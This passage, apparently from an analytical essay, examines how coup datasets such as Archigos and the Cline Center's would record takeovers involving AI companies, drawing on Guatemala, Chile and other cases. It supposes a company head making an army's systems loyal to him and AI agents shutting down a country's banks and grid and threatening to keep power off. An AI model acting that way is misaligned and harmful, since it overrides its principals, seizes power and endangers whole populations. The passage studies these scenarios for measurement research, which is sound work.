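Nobody reading either entry could tell that a company had asked for the coup, because the codes would be the same if the home government had thought of it alone.

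### Supplying foreign officers

The company might also bypass its home government. For example, it might give military officers in another country an AI system that can disable their president's communications, knowing that they plan a coup. The officers would still carry out the removal, so the exit would be irregular. An Archigos coder could reasonably choose "with foreign support", which is not expressly limited to states.

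A Cline coder would probably mark the same coup as military only, because the foreign-backed type requires a foreign power. The two datasets could therefore differ on foreign support even if their coders agreed on every fact.

The 2004 plot to overthrow President Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea is a partial precedent. A group of mercenaries led by Simon Mann, a former British officer, planned it with money from private investors. SamuelRiv's copy of the data lists the plot as a dissident conspiracy and does not mark it as foreign-backed. An AI company that paid for a similar plot would probably be just as hard to find in the data.

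### Taking over the army's machines

Suppose that the head of an AI company has secretly made his own country's military systems loyal to him. The military's drones detain the president, though no officer has joined the plot. The exit is clearly irregular, but none of the types of actor that Archigos lists fits the case.

The coder would probably have to use Archigos's residual category for other means or processes. The president's captors were not protesters or a foreign force. "Domestic military actors" would be misleading because the army's officers did not turn against the president, even though the drones belonged to the army. "Rebel forces" is a little closer, but these forces belonged to the state until that night. Later releases of Archigos have a label for removal by other government actors, but a contractor is not part of the government.

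The Cline Center's coup types fit slightly better. The best match is a dissident coup, which the Center defines as the work of a small group of discontents that can include business owners. A palace coup requires a faction within the government, and a military coup requires military actors to have started it. An auto-coup does not fit either, because the "chief executive" in its definition is the head of the government, not of a company.

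But the label "dissident" would also cover a businessman who hired twenty gunmen, so a researcher would not learn from it that the plotter had used the state's own weapons, which is the most important fact about the case. Marking the coup as "military" as well would record the army's involvement, but a researcher studying disloyal officers would then count officers who had done nothing.

### AI agents acting without authorisation

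Suppose a company's AI agents, while doing an ordinary commercial task, shut down a country's banks and electricity grid. The government loses control of the capital and the president leaves office. If the legislature removes him under the constitution, Archigos coders would record a regular exit. If crowds drive him out, they would record popular protest. "Other means" would be the natural choice only if the agents themselves force him out, perhaps by threatening to keep the power off.

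The next leader's entry might be recorded as regular, because Goemans and colleagues code it that way when a designated successor, such as a vice-president, takes over after an irregular exit.

The event might be missing from the Cline data. The Cline Center counts an event as a coup only if "some person or persons" initiated it, and it excludes purely spontaneous acts. Several hundred AI agents that divided up the work might look organised, but on a literal reading they are not persons. A coder could name the employee who gave them the task, but that would record him as the initiator of a coup he never wanted.

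This case is not corporate backing either, because backing has to be deliberate. The company may have been grossly negligent, but neither dataset provides a way to distinguish its negligence from another company's plot, or to show that AI agents were involved.

### A leader who stays in office

In the last case, the president still gives speeches and signs laws, but the company's head decides the budget and the army's orders because the ministries cannot work without his systems. Archigos coders normally treat the president as the leader in a presidential system, and an exit requires a loss of office, so Archigos would probably record no exit.

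Researchers who record how leaders leave office can look past formal titles, as they did with Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic. If they judged that the company's head had become the effective leader, they would have to record a date and manner of exit for the president. Both would be hard to determine if the ministries had come to depend on the company over several years. If every contract was legal, the exit might count as regular. Trujillo was an easier case because he had already ruled openly as president.

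The company could not be recorded as the leader, because Goemans and colleagues define the effective leader as a person. They also criticise earlier datasets for listing two or more rulers of one country at the same time. If the president and the company's head shared power, the coders would still have to pick one of them.

The Cline rules could more easily cover this case, because they allow a coup to consist of rendering its target "powerless". According to the codebook text that SamuelRiv copied, a coup succeeds if it ends the incumbents' ability to direct national governance, even if the plotters do not take over the state. A company that illegally cut the president off from his ministries overnight could therefore have carried out a successful coup while he was still in the palace. Gaining the same control slowly and lawfully would not meet the definition.

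Powell and Thyne (2011) would probably exclude both versions. They do not count the 1959 events in Argentina, when military pressure forced out President Arturo Frondizi's cabinet, because Frondizi himself remained in office.

### What a coder would need to know about the company

Five facts would cover most of what these codes leave out: who started the plan, and who supplied force, money, technology and information. Each would need a date and a note on the evidence. A company that only persuaded its home government would be recorded as possibly having started the plan, and one that helped foreign officers as having supplied technology. If a company's agents acted without authorisation, it would be recorded as having supplied technology but not as having started the plan.

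The table tries these facts on Guatemala and Chile.

| Fact | Guatemala | Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the plan | 1952: disputed, with a request from United Fruit's lobbyist. 1953: the US government | 1973: Chilean officers |
| Force | Exiles whom the CIA had trained, and its aircraft | The Chilean armed forces |
| Money | 1952: Nicaragua, the Dominican Republic and United Fruit, for the rebels. 1953–54: the CIA | No known company payment to the plotters. ITT and the CIA paid people connected with El Mercurio |
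| Technology | 1952: a United Fruit freighter, reportedly. 1954: the CIA's aircraft and radio station | No known foreign supply for the coup |
| Information | United Fruit's publicity about Communism, and the CIA's false radio reports | El Mercurio's campaign against the government |

The dates matter as much as the names for Guatemala because United Fruit had a large part in the cancelled plan of 1952 but a much smaller known part in the operation that succeeded in 1954. A single column for company involvement would combine the two roles.

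"Who started the plan" is the hardest entry to fill in. For the 1952 plan, a coder would have to choose between Corcoran's request, the CIA's earlier meetings and Somoza's appeal for weapons. Recording the earliest known request and who made it would be safer than deciding who persuaded whom.

For Chile, ITT's offers date from 1970 and the coup from 1973, so they would be recorded separately. ITT would then appear only under money, for its payments to the newspaper El Mercurio, and whether those count depends on how directly a payment has to support the plot. One possible rule is to count payments to anyone who was already working for a removal. ITT's payments after September 1970 would then count, because El Mercurio's owner had discussed a coup in Washington that month. To call the payments backing, a coder would also need evidence that ITT knew what the owner wanted.

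The existing data contain less than this. SamuelRiv's copy lists the coup of 11 September 1973 as military and dissident, with no mark for foreign backing. It also gives the leader's fate as "killed", although Allende shot himself. The missing foreign mark may not be a mistake, because the codebook describes a foreign-backed coup as one in which a foreign power is "the force behind the event", a demanding test for Chile in 1973. But the Cline Center's website describes the same variable as showing that foreign governments "have been involved", and the CIA's funding of the opposition might meet that description. If force and money had separate entries, a coder would not have to choose between the two descriptions.

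### Proving secret support

Coders can record these facts only if somebody uncovers them. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Coup* (2021) classified the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as an attempted dissident coup and left room to add "auto-coup" if evidence emerged that the executive branch was involved. The centre added that type in December 2022, citing evidence that included sworn testimony to a House of Representatives committee.

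This took almost two years, even though the attack had failed, people had watched it live, and Congress could question witnesses. If the head of an AI company took over his own country, he could stop any such inquiry, so the data might be least reliable for secret takeovers that succeeded.

Evidence can also appear much later. The State Department published the CIA summary that links Corcoran to the 1952 plan in a volume released 51 years after the plan. Researchers can revise old entries in their datasets in response to such discoveries, and the Cline Center updated its entries for Brazil (1945) and the Congo (1968) in January 2025.

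Technological support may be harder to prove than financial support. A secret payment goes to a particular recipient, but a company may sell the same AI model to thousands of customers. Investigators would have to show that the company adapted the model for the plotters or knew what they intended. If the plot failed, the company's head could also claim that the AI agents had acted alone. The best evidence against the head would probably be the company's own training records and logs.

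A search that finds nothing may therefore say little. Suppose a coder thinks there is a 10% chance that a company backed a coup, and that a search would uncover such backing 30% of the time. If the search finds nothing, and assuming that it never produces false evidence, the chance falls only to about 7%:

*0.10 × 0.70 / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 0.07*

If the search would have uncovered the backing 90% of the time, the chance would fall to about 1%. In the first case the coder should enter "unknown" rather than "none".
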